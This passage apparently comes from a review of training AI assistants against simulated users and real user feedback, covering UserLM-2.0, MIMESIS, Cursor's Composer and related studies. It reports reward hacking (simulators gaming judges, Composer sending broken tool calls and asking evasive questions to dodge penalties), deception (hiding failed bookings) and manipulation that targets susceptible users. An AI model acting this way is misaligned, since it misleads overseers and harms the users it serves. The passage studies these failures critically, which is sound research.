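The reward is capped at 5, so a score of 7 earns no more than a score of 5. The reason for the cap is reward hacking: in preliminary runs, the simulator learned to write messages that the judge rated as more human than the person's own.

Wang and colleagues also showed such pairs to 360 people and asked which message the real user had written. A perfect simulator would be chosen half the time. In Reddit discussions, the simulator trained by imitation alone was chosen 41% of the time, and adding the Turing reward clearly improved this to 50%. In chats, imitation alone had already brought the simulator to about chance level, at 49%. The Turing reward raised this to 57%, so people picked the simulator's messages more often than the real ones. Wang and colleagues count the 57% as a success, but the cap may not have fully prevented the exaggeration it was meant to stop.

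More fundamentally, a judge who compares single messages can't check how often a simulator does something. If 40% of real users clarify the date and 60% write "just do it", a simulator that always writes "just do it" produces a believable message every time.

A classifier that learns from many real and simulated conversations can detect this. Such a classifier is called a discriminator, and the best possible one gives a message the probability

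D = p_real / (p_real + p_sim)

of being real, where the two p's are how often real and simulated users write it. For "just do it", D is 0.6/(0.6 + 1), or 0.375. For a clarification, which this simulator never writes, D is 1. Rewarding the simulator for a high D therefore pushes it to clarify more often, and the pressure disappears when it clarifies 40% of the time and D is 0.5 for both messages. This works only if the discriminator keeps learning as the simulator changes.

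The successor to UserLM, released in October 2026, uses this approach. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* by Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), the simulator is UserLM-2.0, built on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. After a stage of imitation, it trains on whole conversations with the reward

r = quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination)

Quality is 0 if the simulator copies its instructions, repeats itself word for word or takes on the assistant's role, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the task's details that the simulator communicates. Naturalness is 1 if the discriminator rates the user's side of the conversation as more than 50% likely to be real, and 0 otherwise. Termination adds 0.2 if the simulator ends the conversation once it has communicated every detail, and subtracts 0.2 if it ends the conversation too soon.

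Each part discourages a shortcut that another part would encourage. A simulator could get full coverage by putting every requirement into its first message, but people rarely do that, so the message would be judged less natural. To keep the simulator from paraphrasing its instructions one by one, Gul and colleagues give it only an abstract version of the task, while the coverage judge uses the full list of details.

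When the discriminator stayed fixed, the simulator gamed the naturalness reward, reaching the maximum within 75 training steps by writing much longer messages in fewer turns. Gul and colleagues therefore retrain the discriminator every 25 steps on a mix of the simulator's latest and older conversations. They also tried using language models to judge naturalness. The table gives the share of conversations that at least one of three detectors classified as human, and the share that were valid, meaning they also covered at least 80% of the task, ended properly and passed the quality check.

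| Simulator | Passed as human (%) | Valid (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol, role-played | 10.2 | 6.7 |
| UserLM (2025) | 50.2 | 13.0 |
| UserLM-2.0 after imitation only | 68.2 | 27.8 |
| Trained with no naturalness reward | 42.0 | 20.7 |
| Trained with a fixed discriminator | 11.3 | 7.8 |
| Trained with a judge model's rating | 14.0 | 10.5 |
| UserLM-2.0 | 71.8 | 46.2 |
| Real users | 100 | 80.2 |

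The simulators whose naturalness reward came from a fixed discriminator or a judge's rating sounded less human than one trained with no naturalness reward.

UserLM-2.0 is a considerable advance in staying on task, but the evidence that it sounds natural is mixed, despite the 71.8%. One of the three detectors, trained specifically to catch the simulator under test, gave UserLM-2.0's conversations an average probability of 9% of being real, down from 25% before reinforcement learning. It gave real conversations 96%. A second detector, trained on conversations from all the simulators, also rated UserLM-2.0 less natural after reinforcement learning. Only the third, a commercial detector of AI-written text, rated it more natural. Reinforcement learning seems to have left patterns that a specialized classifier can learn. An assistant in a long training run might learn them too, and adapt to habits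 that real users don't have.

The coverage reward may introduce a bias of its own. Gul and colleagues extracted each task from a real conversation, so it contains only what the user said there. If someone asked for an invitation for "03/04" and left without explaining the date, the extracted task would leave the date ambiguous. A simulator with a high coverage score therefore behaves like a user who eventually states everything they want, and an assistant trained with it could learn to ask too many questions.

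### Simulated users who resist

Developers may want more from a simulated user than realism. If real customers give in to false urgency, a realistic simulated customer will too, and an assistant rewarded for sales will learn to create false urgency. In *UserLM-R1*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) want a simulated user that bargains and resists manipulation in sales and hiring conversations that the assistant starts.

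The simulators have 8 and 32 billion parameters and generate reasoning before each message. Every simulated user has a fixed profile, covering background, personality and style of speech, and a changing one, which records goals and levels of trust, emotion, patience and participation. In its reasoning, the simulator infers the agent's goal, plans a response and updates these levels. The simulator is first fine-tuned on examples, then trained with two kinds of reward. The first uses simple rules to check the format and penalize very short reasoning. For the second, a judge scores consistency with the profile, the quality of the reasoning, whether the message follows from it, and whether the user spots a trap and takes back the initiative.

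Zhang and colleagues tested the simulators on 220 situations with 11 kinds of manipulation, including false urgency and appeals to money already spent. The larger simulator scored 76.6 out of 100, compared with 60.2 for Gemini-2.5-Flash and 53.4 for the Qwen3 model it was built from. In ordinary conversations, it only matched DeepSeek-R1. The tests measure much the same qualities that the training rewarded, so they are better evidence that the training worked than that the simulator is realistic. Zhang and colleagues also trained retail and hiring agents against the simulator. These agents did better than agents trained against DeepSeek-R1 playing the user, particularly with assertive customers and demanding experts.

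Lin and Tomlin worried that an assistant would find some wording that makes a simulated customer agree to anything. A simulator that resists such tactics reduces that danger and keeps training from rewarding manipulation that would work on real people. But it may also reject honest persuasion that a real customer would welcome, and an assistant trained against it could learn to argue too hard. Developers have to choose between simulating how people actually react and how they would react on reflection, and most measures of simulator quality favor the former.

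### When the simulated user also supplies the lesson

In the designs so far, the simulated user mainly determines what happens next in the conversation, and something else usually evaluates the assistant. Phan and colleagues, most of them at Meta, also take part of the training signal from the simulated user.

The MIMESIS simulator comes in versions with 4 and 9 billion parameters. It first learns to write users' messages from recorded conversations. It then trains on ThoughtTrace, a collection of chats in which people reported why they had sent each message and what they thought of the assistant's replies. From these reports it learns to write a private thought before each message. A last stage of reinforcement learning includes practice in 13 patterns of behavior found in ThoughtTrace, such as gradually raising demands, keeping criteria hidden and refusing to clarify. The reward for this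 practice depends on whether the simulator shows an assigned pattern naturally and at a suitable moment, not on how common the pattern is among real users. The simulator can therefore learn to refuse clarification convincingly without learning the value of q.

Once the simulator is fixed, an agent trains against it with an ordinary reward for completing tasks. After each conversation, another model, the coach, reads the agent's reply, the simulated user's private thought and the user's next message, then writes a short note on how the reply could have been better. Suppose the agent writes an invitation for March 4, and the simulated user thinks, "I said it was for my London office." The coach might note that the mention of London points to April 3.

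The agent doesn't rewrite its reply. A copy of the agent that has the note calculates how probable each word of the original reply would have been, and training compares this with the probability without the note:

Δ = log π(word ∣ H, note) − log π(word ∣ H)

g = σ(βΔ)

L = L_task − α · average of g log π(word ∣ H)

Here σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, β sets how sharply the weight g responds to the note, and α sets how much the coaching counts beside the task reward. Suppose that without the note the agent gives "March" a probability of 0.8 and "April" 0.2, and that the note changes these to 0.4 and 0.6. With β = 1, the weight is 0.33 for "March" and 0.75 for "April". Coaching therefore reinforces "April" where the agent wrote it more than twice as strongly as it reinforces "March" where the agent wrote that. It still reinforces "March" because this part of the loss never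 lowers a word's probability directly. Only the task reward discourages bad replies. In use, the agent has neither the notes nor anyone's private thoughts.

Phan and colleagues tested agents in the eight *UserRL* environments with nine simulated users that none of the agents had met in training.

| Training | Average score with nine unfamiliar simulated users |
|---|---|
| Task reward, GPT-5.5 as the user | 26.10 |
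| Task reward, MIMESIS (9B) as the user | 29.54 |
| Task reward and coaching, MIMESIS (9B) as the user | 31.09 |

The better simulator accounts for 3.4 points of the gain and coaching for 1.6. Both changes helped with all nine users, though coaching added only 0.2 points with one of them. The agent trained with GPT-5.5 did worse than the one trained with MIMESIS even when the closely related GPT-5.6 played the user, so similarity between the training and test users can't explain the result. But all nine users were language models, which may share habits that people lack.

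This method is attractive because the simulated user's thoughts can show which reply went wrong and why, which real users seldom write down. It also provides feedback on individual replies, which reward-to-go can only approximate.

The thoughts are a model's guesses about people, and they may be wrong. When a separate test of the outcome provides the reward, an unrealistic simulator gives the assistant the wrong practice, but the reward still measures what the developers intended. If the simulated user also provides the reward, the same mistake affects both the conversations and the reward, and nothing outside the simulator corrects it.

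Coaching also conflicts with MONA's rule that the overseer should judge a step without seeing its result, because the coach writes its note after reading the user's reaction. If a simulated user reads one of assistant B's remarks and thinks, "Good, I can stop worrying about it," the coach may recommend more reassurance. Phan and colleagues also keep a task reward, which limits this effect because reassurance doesn't complete any task.

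PersuadeGym has no such limit. The simulated user starts out strongly agreeing with a claim, and the model playing the user reports its new opinion in the same output as its reply. The assistant earns one-sixth of a point for each of the six steps the user moves toward strong disagreement. This trains the assistant to steer the user's professed opinion, and nothing checks whether its arguments are true or whether the user had good reason to change their mind. The 8B model that Qian and colleagues trained averaged 0.53, enough to move a simulated user from strong agreement to about neutral, while GPT-4o averaged 0.38. An outside judge that scored the arguments' accuracy would at least stop false ones from earning as much as true ones.

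## Do gains against simulated users carry over to people?

An assistant that scores well with a simulated user may have learned to deal with people, or only with that simulator. Suh and colleagues tested this by training copies of one assistant against different simulated users and asking people to choose between the trained copies.

Every copy started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with 3 billion parameters. Each trained with GRPO on roughly 100,000 simulated conversations, and the same two judge models scored them all. Only the simulated user differed, and the simulators all came from one 14-billion-parameter model, so none had an advantage in size.

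The basic role-played simulator used a prompt from *CollabLLM* with instructions to be vague at first and make occasional mistakes. A second version opened with a real user's first message from WildChat. A third also received a random persona, such as an impatient user or a careless typist. The learned simulator was the same model fine-tuned on the user turns of about 270,000 WildChat conversations, and it also began with a real first message.

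### What people preferred

The 283 participants each wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with help from two unlabeled assistants. For at least five turns, they chose the better of two replies, and the conversation continued from that reply.

The assistant trained against the basic role-played simulator won 50.6% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant, counting a tie as half a win. The 95% confidence interval ran from 46.5% to 54.9%, so people showed no clear preference. The assistant trained against the learned simulator won 58.1% against the untrained assistant (54.3% to 61.8%) and 57.3% against the assistant trained against the role-played simulator (53.4% to 61.1%).

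The role-play-trained assistant raised its judges' score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 with its own simulated user, but participants' choices showed no sign of that gain. The gain from training with the learned simulator did carry over to participants, but it was modest, and the untrained assistant still won about 42% of the time. Participants often described the better assistant's replies as personal and attentive to context, and sometimes as too long.

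Each conversation continued from the reply the participant chose, so both assistants always worked from the same history. The study therefore compares single replies in the middle of real conversations. It doesn't show which assistant would have produced the better document working alone. If an assistant asked a question that would help two turns later, the participant would choose that reply only if they liked it immediately.

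The 57.3% result also has two possible causes, the first messages and the later turns. The learned simulator started from real first messages, while the basic role-played one invented its own.

### Tests with real chats and unfamiliar simulators

WildBench, an automated test, separates the two causes. It consists of 1,024 real conversations that its developers held out from WildChat. The assistant writes the next reply, and judge models check it against about 11 requirements specific to that conversation. Suh and colleagues used three judges that were not used in training.

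| Training | Requirements met (%) | Wins against the untrained assistant (%) | Score with an unfamiliar learned simulator (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1 | | 61.1 |
| Basic role-played simulator | 53.6 | 55.4 | 73.0 |
| Role-played, real first message | 56.6 | 59.9 | 74.7 |
| Role-played, real first message and personas | 57.7 | 61.3 | 76.8 |
| Learned simulator | 61.5 | 68.4 | 82.8 |
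| Single replies to real chats, no simulator | 61.0 | 67.9 | 80.9 |

The basic role-played simulator and the learned one are 7.9 points apart in requirements met. Real first messages account for 3.0 of those points. The other 4.9 depend on how the simulated user behaves after the first message, and personas recover only 1.1 of them. The four simulators ranked in the same order when the assistant was a smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter model.

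For the last column, Suh's team built a second learned simulator from later chats with newer OpenAI models and used it only for testing. When the basic role-played simulator played the user, the assistant trained on it scored 88.5, and the assistant trained on the first learned simulator scored 88.7. When the second learned simulator played the user, the assistant trained on the basic simulator trailed by 9.8 points. A developer who tests an assistant only with the simulator used to train it would miss this difference.

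Suh and colleagues suggest that tests with unfamiliar simulators could be a practical substitute for tests with people, but the table gives a reason for caution. The assistant trained on basic role-play beat the untrained one by 12 points with the unfamiliar simulator, yet people had no preference between them. The people had different tasks, which may explain part of the discrepancy. But the scores with the unfamiliar simulator come from the judges used in training, and an assistant that has learned what those judges score highly will keep its advantage whoever plays the user.

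The choice of simulator mattered most in open-ended work. Compared with the assistant trained on basic role-play, the one trained with the learned simulator met 12.9 points more of the requirements in creative writing, 11.8 more in role-playing and 10.2 more in editing. In mathematics and coding, the difference was not statistically significant. Suh's team think success in those fields depends mainly on problem-solving ability, which this training hardly changed. A judge's taste also matters most in creative writing, so the pattern alone doesn't prove that the assistant learned more about users.

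A larger simulator helped only if it had learned from real users. Assistants trained with learned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8% of the requirements. With role-played simulators, the figure went from 57.7% to 57.5% after a switch to a newer and stronger 14-billion-parameter model, and then to 59.2% with a 32-billion-parameter one. Neither change was statistically significant. A stronger model probably writes more fluently without writing more like a user.

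### Real chats without a simulated user

The table's last row, from an appendix, matters most for the dispute over environments. Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant on real WildChat conversations in a single-turn setup, with the same judges but nobody responding to its replies.

The assistant trained on single turns beat all three that had trained with role-played simulators, winning 57.3% to 63.0% of the comparisons on WildBench. It tied with the one trained with the learned simulator, winning 49.3%. Multi-turn training was therefore not enough to beat single-turn training on WildBench. In conversations with five different simulated users, however, the assistant trained with the learned simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher out of 100.

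Much of the benefit may therefore come from seeing what real users write, which logged chats can provide. On this evidence, training with a user who responds adds another point or two on the judges' scale. Each test favors the assistant whose training it resembles. WildBench scores one reply to a logged conversation, which is what the single-turn assistant practiced, while the tests with simulators are closer to multi-turn training. Human raters did not compare these two assistants.

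The experiment has other limits. A leading commercial model has had far more training than a 3-billion-parameter one, so it might gain less from a learned simulator or exploit more of the simulator's faults. Simulated conversations had at most five exchanges, which leaves little room for strategies whose benefits come late. All the conversations were in English.

The learned simulator may also become less reliable as training proceeds. It was trained on people's conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and an assistant that changes during training will produce conversations unlike those. Suh's team suggest starting each simulated conversation partway through a real one and simulating only a few more turns. This limits the simulator's errors, but it also leaves fewer turns for the benefit of a clarifying question to appear.

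### People and simulators on the same tasks

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared simulators with people directly in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people and 31 simulators play the customer in the 165 customer-service tasks of τ-bench, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose models as the customer, reaching 77.8% with the easiest. Phan and colleagues give the same 63.6% for people, but their simulated results come from a GPT-5.5 agent. If they took the human figure from Zhou, Sun and colleagues, part of their wider gap reflects the stronger agent.

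The transcripts suggest why simulated customers are easier. People used three words or fewer in 29% of their messages, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. They included polite phrases in 15% of their messages, while GPT-4o did so in 49%. In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When asked for a name and ZIP code, the person typed only those, got an authentication error at first, and later wasn't sure which order it was. The conversation took eight turns, compared with three when GPT-4o played the customer and answered in full sentences.

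Simulators can also be too difficult. The agent did worse than with people when its user was UserLM or one of the three other models fine-tuned to act as users or to sound human. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' trouble with complicated instructions, not to greater realism. UserLM sometimes opened by introducing itself as the customer-service agent.

Simulated customers were poor judges of the service as well. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did by 55% of the scale. Human customers also disagreed with τ-bench's automatic reward, which checks whether the final database is right. They rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check as successful, and a third of those that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of this disagreement comes from known faults in the benchmark, and customers can't see the database. Still, an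 agent trained on that reward would learn something other than what satisfies customers.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found errors in both directions. The study tested GPT-4o as the agent on 18 retail tasks, three from each of six difficulty levels. The levels were set by the share of five runs in which the agent succeeded with GPT-4o also playing the customer, so the agent's average success rate with simulated customers was 50% by design. With people in the United States, the rate was 45.2%.

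These averages are close, but the results on individual tasks differed. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with the simulator, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs. Chance explains part of this pattern. An agent that completes a task one time in five will still fail five times in a row about a third of the time, which puts the task in the hardest group. New simulated runs on the same tasks would show how much of the error chance doesn't explain.

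The errors also varied between groups of people. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gap between simulated and human success rates, measured level by level, was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Among participants aged 55 and over, the success rate was 52.1% for the first group and 33.4% for the second, though the second figure comes from only 22 people. Differences between young adults in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States were smaller and not statistically significant.

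Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people to find out who was at fault. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated failures and 24.5% of those with people. The customer alone was at fault in 40.0% of the simulated failures and 62.2% of those with people. An agent that trains with such simulators gets plenty of practice at avoiding its own mistakes but too little at recovering from a customer's misunderstanding.

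The people in both studies were also playing a role. They followed written instructions and had no real air purifier to return, so they may have been more careless or less persistent than real customers.

### Losing the goal or the persona

Some simulator errors come from losing track of the assigned goal. In *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI*, Mehri, Yang and colleagues (2025) divided each simulated customer's instructions into parts, such as tasks, preferences, facts about the customer and rules of behavior. Another model updated the status of each part after every turn. Prompted simulators failed on roughly 10% to 40% of the parts, depending on the model and the set of tasks.

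The team also examined about 50 conversations in which two small models played the customer. In 33% of the failures the simulator forgot or confused parts of the goal, and in 23% it contradicted its instructions, for example by inventing credit card details that the customer wasn't supposed to have. In 21% it ended the conversation too early or never ended it. In the rest it ran out of turns or got stuck on one part of the goal.

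Such lapses can distort training. Suppose a simulated customer is instructed to insist on a cash refund but forgets and accepts store credit. An agent rewarded for settling requests would learn that offering store credit works.

Mehri and colleagues reduced the problem by giving the simulator an updated list of what it had and hadn't done before each message. They then fine-tuned smaller models on the resulting conversations and used reinforcement learning to reward progress toward the goal. This raised the average share of the goal's parts that a simulator got right by up to 14.1 points. The trained simulators were still worst at following rules of behavior, such as revealing little about oneself, which make a customer difficult to serve. On the retail tasks, one trained simulator attempted or completed 97.1% of its tasks but kept only 38.2% of these rules, slightly fewer than before training.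 The measure is strict, because a single lapse counts as breaking the rule for the whole conversation.

Personas can drift in the same way. *Point of Order* (2025) measures how accurately turns can be attributed to the right speaker early and late in long simulations of civic deliberation. Between early and late turns, this accuracy changed by an average of 0.128 with prompted personas and 0.080 with fine-tuned ones. The fine-tuned personas were steadier in 12 of 18 comparisons. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains directly for consistency.

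A consistent simulator can still be unrealistic. The people in the retail study often misunderstood their instructions or followed only part of them, so a realistic simulator would have to make such mistakes about as often as people do, and at similar points. Neither goal tracking nor the comparison of early and late turns tests for this.

### Realism and usefulness

A simulator is useful for training if the assistant it produces does well with people. One can write what developers lose by using simulator u as

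loss(u) = V(π*) − V(πᵤ)

where V is the average value of an assistant's conversations with people, π* is the best possible assistant, and πᵤ is the one that results from training against u. The simulator's own accuracy doesn't appear in the formula. It matters only through its effect on what the assistant learns.

In the ambiguous date example, a less accurate simulator can do less harm. Asking is better than guessing if more than 20% of users clarify. Suppose 50% of real users clarify and the simulator does so 90% of the time. The simulator is off by 40 points, but the assistant correctly learns to ask, so nothing is lost. Now suppose 25% of real users clarify and the simulator does so 15% of the time. The simulator is off by only 10 points, but the assistant learns to guess, which is worth 0.5, when asking would have been worth 0.525. This loss is small because the two choices are nearly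 equal in value. If 90% of real users clarified and the simulator rarely did, the loss would be 0.35.

The measurements are consistent with a loose connection. Suh and colleagues compared simulated messages with real ones in nine ways. Ranking the simulators by similarity in meaning, similarity in length or stopping at the right point gave broadly the same order as ranking the assistants trained with them, but ranking the simulators by average word length or capitalization did not.

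Even the simulator's skill at predicting real users' messages was a poor guide to how much the assistant improved. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Increasing the learned simulator from 7 to 14 billion parameters reduced its perplexity on real users' messages from 4.85 to 4.22, and the assistant trained with it met 0.8 points more of the WildBench requirements. Increasing it to 32 billion reduced perplexity only to 4.01, but the assistant gained 3.3 points. Each figure comes from a single training run, so chance may have affected the results.

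Zhou and colleagues combine measures of how users talk, how often the agent succeeds with them and how they rate it into an index from 0 to 100. Groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7, the best simulator 76.0, GPT-4o 71.2 and UserLM only 62.0. Yet the simulator that produced the best assistants in Suh's experiment was built with UserLM's method. The likely explanation is that the settings differ, and a simulator can be good enough for one kind of conversation and useless for another. People in WildChat mostly ask for help with writing or code, so training on their messages does little to prepare a simulator to play a customer with an order number and a page of instructions.

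Personas gave similarly mixed results. In a small test on 50 customer-service tasks, prompting GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors lowered its index from 70.9 to 64.6. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%, but expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%. Suh's personas, by contrast, slightly improved the trained assistant. Variety may help in training even when its proportions are wrong, because an assistant trained with some impatient users has a chance to learn how to respond to them.

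The index also leaves out how users react to what the agent does, which is what an environment most needs to get right. Its measures of how users talk are averages over all of a user's messages, regardless of what the agent had just done. A simulator could match all these averages and still react the same way to good and bad replies.

Settling the question therefore requires testing the trained assistant with people, as Suh's team argue, but with a stronger design than theirs. Each person would have a whole conversation with one randomly assigned assistant, and the conversation would be scored on whether they got what they came for. One of the assistants should be trained on single replies to real chats, since using a simulator takes more resources and is worthwhile only if it gives better results. Detecting small differences requires many participants. Distinguishing a 52% win rate from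 50% takes about 2,400 independent judgments, and more if each person supplies several. The results should also be broken down by group, because a simulator may represent some users badly without this showing in the average.

Few developers can run such a test for every version of a simulator. Zhou and colleagues recommend running simulators widely and having people repeat a smaller set of tasks, both easy and hard, to check that the agents' ranking stays the same. Developers could also do this check during training by periodically having a small group of people talk to the current assistant and comparing their results with the simulated scores. If the simulated scores kept rising after people's results had leveled off, the simulator would no longer be good enough for that assistant, even if it had been realistic at the start.

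## What happens when real users' reactions become the reward

A developer whose model already has many users can train it on their reactions instead of simulating them. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, has done this with its coding model, Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that it is "much easier to simulate the computer than the person using it."

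Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a simulated training environment that consists of a codebase and an isolated container for running code. Only software tools respond to the model as it works, so no programmer objects to an edit or changes the request halfway. Jackson and colleagues see promise in using language models to play users, but expect them to introduce errors that training with real users avoids.

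### A new version every five hours

Cursor begins each training cycle by serving the current version of the model to its users. Software in the editor records how they respond. Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions, converts the responses into rewards, and adjusts all the model's weights. It then runs the new version through a set of tests, including one drawn from its own engineers' coding sessions. If the scores haven't dropped significantly, the new version replaces the old one. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day.

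This speed means that users react to nearly the same model that training adjusts. Many reactions to a month-old version would concern mistakes that the current one no longer makes. The learned simulator in Suh's experiment had a similar weakness. Even recent reactions are individually noisy, and each update needs many of them.

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which randomly divide users between two versions. Edits stayed in the user's codebase 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-ups 3.13% less often, and response time fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest: if one message in ten had been dissatisfied before, a relative drop of 3.13% would remove about three such messages per thousand. Jackson and colleagues give no error margins. The first two measures also resemble the reactions that Cursor rewards, so they are better evidence that the training worked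 as designed than that it led to better software.

### Two ways to avoid a bad score

When Composer needs to read a file or run a command, it sends a tool call. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, so Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by sending broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Training probably taught this indirectly, since a discarded example can't make any behavior more likely. Each penalty for failing with valid calls made those calls less likely on hard tasks, which made broken ones more likely. Cursor now counts broken calls as negative examples.

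In the second case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but under this reward function the incentive to ask remained however often it asked, and the share of replies with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward.

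A simplified reward shows why such questions can have little to do with the user. Suppose an edit that lasts earns 1, an edit that the user undoes earns −1, and a question earns 0. If an edit has a probability p of lasting, making it is worth

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

which is below 0 whenever p is less than 0.5. At p = 0.4 the model asks, even if this user never answers questions. At p = 0.6 it goes ahead, even if an answer would have made success certain. The share of users who clarify decided what to do about the ambiguous date, but it doesn't appear in this calculation. A programmer who saw only the questions might still take them for care about what the programmer wanted. To find out, a developer could check whether the model asks more often when users tend to answer or when its own edits tend to fail.

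Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with when the users are real. A model that cheats in a simulation simply gets a higher score, but people trying to finish their work complain, so each attempted hack becomes a bug report. This argument holds only if the complaints lower the reward by more than the cheating raises it. In the case of the clarifying questions they evidently didn't, and only separate monitoring revealed the fault. Simulated training needs monitoring too. While training Composer 2, Cursor saw the model write long passages of reasoning into code comments, or stop using any tool except the terminal, and added rewards to discourage these habits.

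### Follow-up messages as corrections

Chat users rarely offer praise, but they often say what they want changed. For *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), Jin, Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify user messages from WildChat. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction, while 26.5% refined an earlier request or commented on the reply. After the fifth turn, such refinements and comments made up 83% of messages. The team, mostly at Meta, presents its work as a core part of the "era of experience" that Silver and Sutton called for.

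Their first method uses the follow-up as a correction. If a user asks for more detail, the model rewrites its previous reply accordingly, and the rewrite y₊ and the original y₋ become a pair for DPO, which trains directly on ranked replies. A language model also summarizes the user's earlier conversations in a profile, p. With x for the conversation before the reply and π₀ for the starting model, training maximizes

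log σ( β [ log π(y₊ ∣ x, p)/π₀(y₊ ∣ x, p) − log π(y₋ ∣ x, p)/π₀(y₋ ∣ x, p) ] )

which makes the rewrite more likely, relative to the original, for a user with that profile.

The second method covers requests that brought no useful follow-up. The model writes 64 replies to each one, a reward model with access to the profile scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring replies become the preference pair.

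The table gives how often o3, acting as the judge, preferred a trained model's reply to the one ChatGPT had originally given.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Wins (%) | Wins with the user's profile in the prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 31.3 |
| Rewrites made without the user's feedback | 46.3 | 47.3 |
| Rewrites guided by the user's feedback | 52.0 | 54.9 |
| Rewards that ignore the profile | 47.9 | 48.4 |
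| Rewards that use the profile | 51.3 | 52.5 |

Ten people also compared replies for 50 turns each. They preferred the models trained with the two methods to the untrained model 72.6% and 74.0% of the time.

Most of the improvement didn't depend on the users' reactions. In the first column, rewrites guided by feedback raised the win rate by 19.5 points, while rewrites without feedback raised it by 13.8. The follow-ups account for the other 5.7 points. The profiles account for 3.4 points of the gain from rewards.

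The method also relies heavily on a reward model. Some users give harmful feedback or contradict their own earlier requests, so Jin and colleagues discard any rewrite that the reward model scores below the original, and they filter the remaining data for quality. Without this filtering, the gain in the judge's evaluation was 2.5 points instead of 23.4.

The users in this data were reacting to ChatGPT, not to the model being trained. To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, Jin and colleagues kept the users' messages and had Llama write new replies to fit them. A user who asked for statistics was therefore complaining about an answer that is no longer in the training data. The team expects much larger gains from continually updating a model on reactions to its own replies, which is close to what Cursor does for code.

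Unlike rewarding satisfaction, using follow-ups as corrections gives the model no credit for a pleased message, so assistant B's remarks about low standards wouldn't earn a reward. The profile-based rewards offer less protection against such remarks because they favor whatever the user seems to like.

Other attempts to learn from follow-ups have had mixed results. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that using the content of the feedback improved answers to short test questions but not to the longer, more complex ones in WildBench. *WildReward* (2026), which builds reward models from follow-ups in WildChat, points out that users often react badly even when a model is right to refuse. Counting every complaint as a failure would therefore train the model to refuse less, including when it should refuse.

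### Users who reward harmful advice

The most direct experiment on manipulation used simulated ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model whose behavior in their tests was almost entirely acceptable. They put it in four kinds of conversation where a harmful reply could please the user.

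| Conversation | What brought good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Personal problems | support for a harmful wish, such as returning to heroin | to encourage it |
| Bookings | no mention that the booking tool had failed, which the user couldn't see | to claim success or steer the user away from booking |
| Advice on a risky choice, such as skipping transplant medication | the user making that choice and enjoying it | to leave out the dangers |
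| Politics | agreement | to agree strongly, even with calls for violence |

In each round, the model talked with simulated users, and a language model estimated how those users would rate its replies. The researchers then updated the model with an algorithm called KTO, using the best-rated conversations as positive examples and the worst-rated as negative ones. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds.

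The researchers then made only some users susceptible, in the conversations about personal problems. The model could read about each user's character in a stored history. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies, the model learned to give those users harmful replies and behaved well with the rest. In one demonstration, a user named Mateo admits that he yells at his staff and snaps at his wife, and says he wants to control his anger. When the history described him as independent, the model praised his courage and offered to explore the causes. When it described him as gullible, the model blamed his staff and family and told him to assert his dominance.

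Training on user ratings gives a model a small but consistent incentive to target susceptible users. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible and rate harmful advice 1 and good advice 0, while everyone else does the reverse. A model that always gives good advice averages 0.98, and one that always gives harmful advice averages 0.02. A model that tells the two groups apart and gives each the advice it prefers averages 1. A developer who watched only the average rating would see a slight improvement while every susceptible user received harmful advice. The model has learned to distinguish its users, as a good tutor would, but it is rewarded for using that knowledge to harm some of them.

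Scoring one reply at a time would not have prevented this, because in the conversations about personal problems and politics, the simulated user already rated the model's reply without sending another message. Williams and colleagues also tried training over up to ten steps, but it was unstable and did not significantly increase harm compared with one or two steps. Their results therefore don't test the prediction that longer horizons encourage more manipulation.

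Both remedies had limited success. Mixing in standard safety data, up to 75% of the total, did little to stop the model from encouraging harmful wishes. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every case. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. When one user worried about subtitles at a film festival, it agreed that they could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first.

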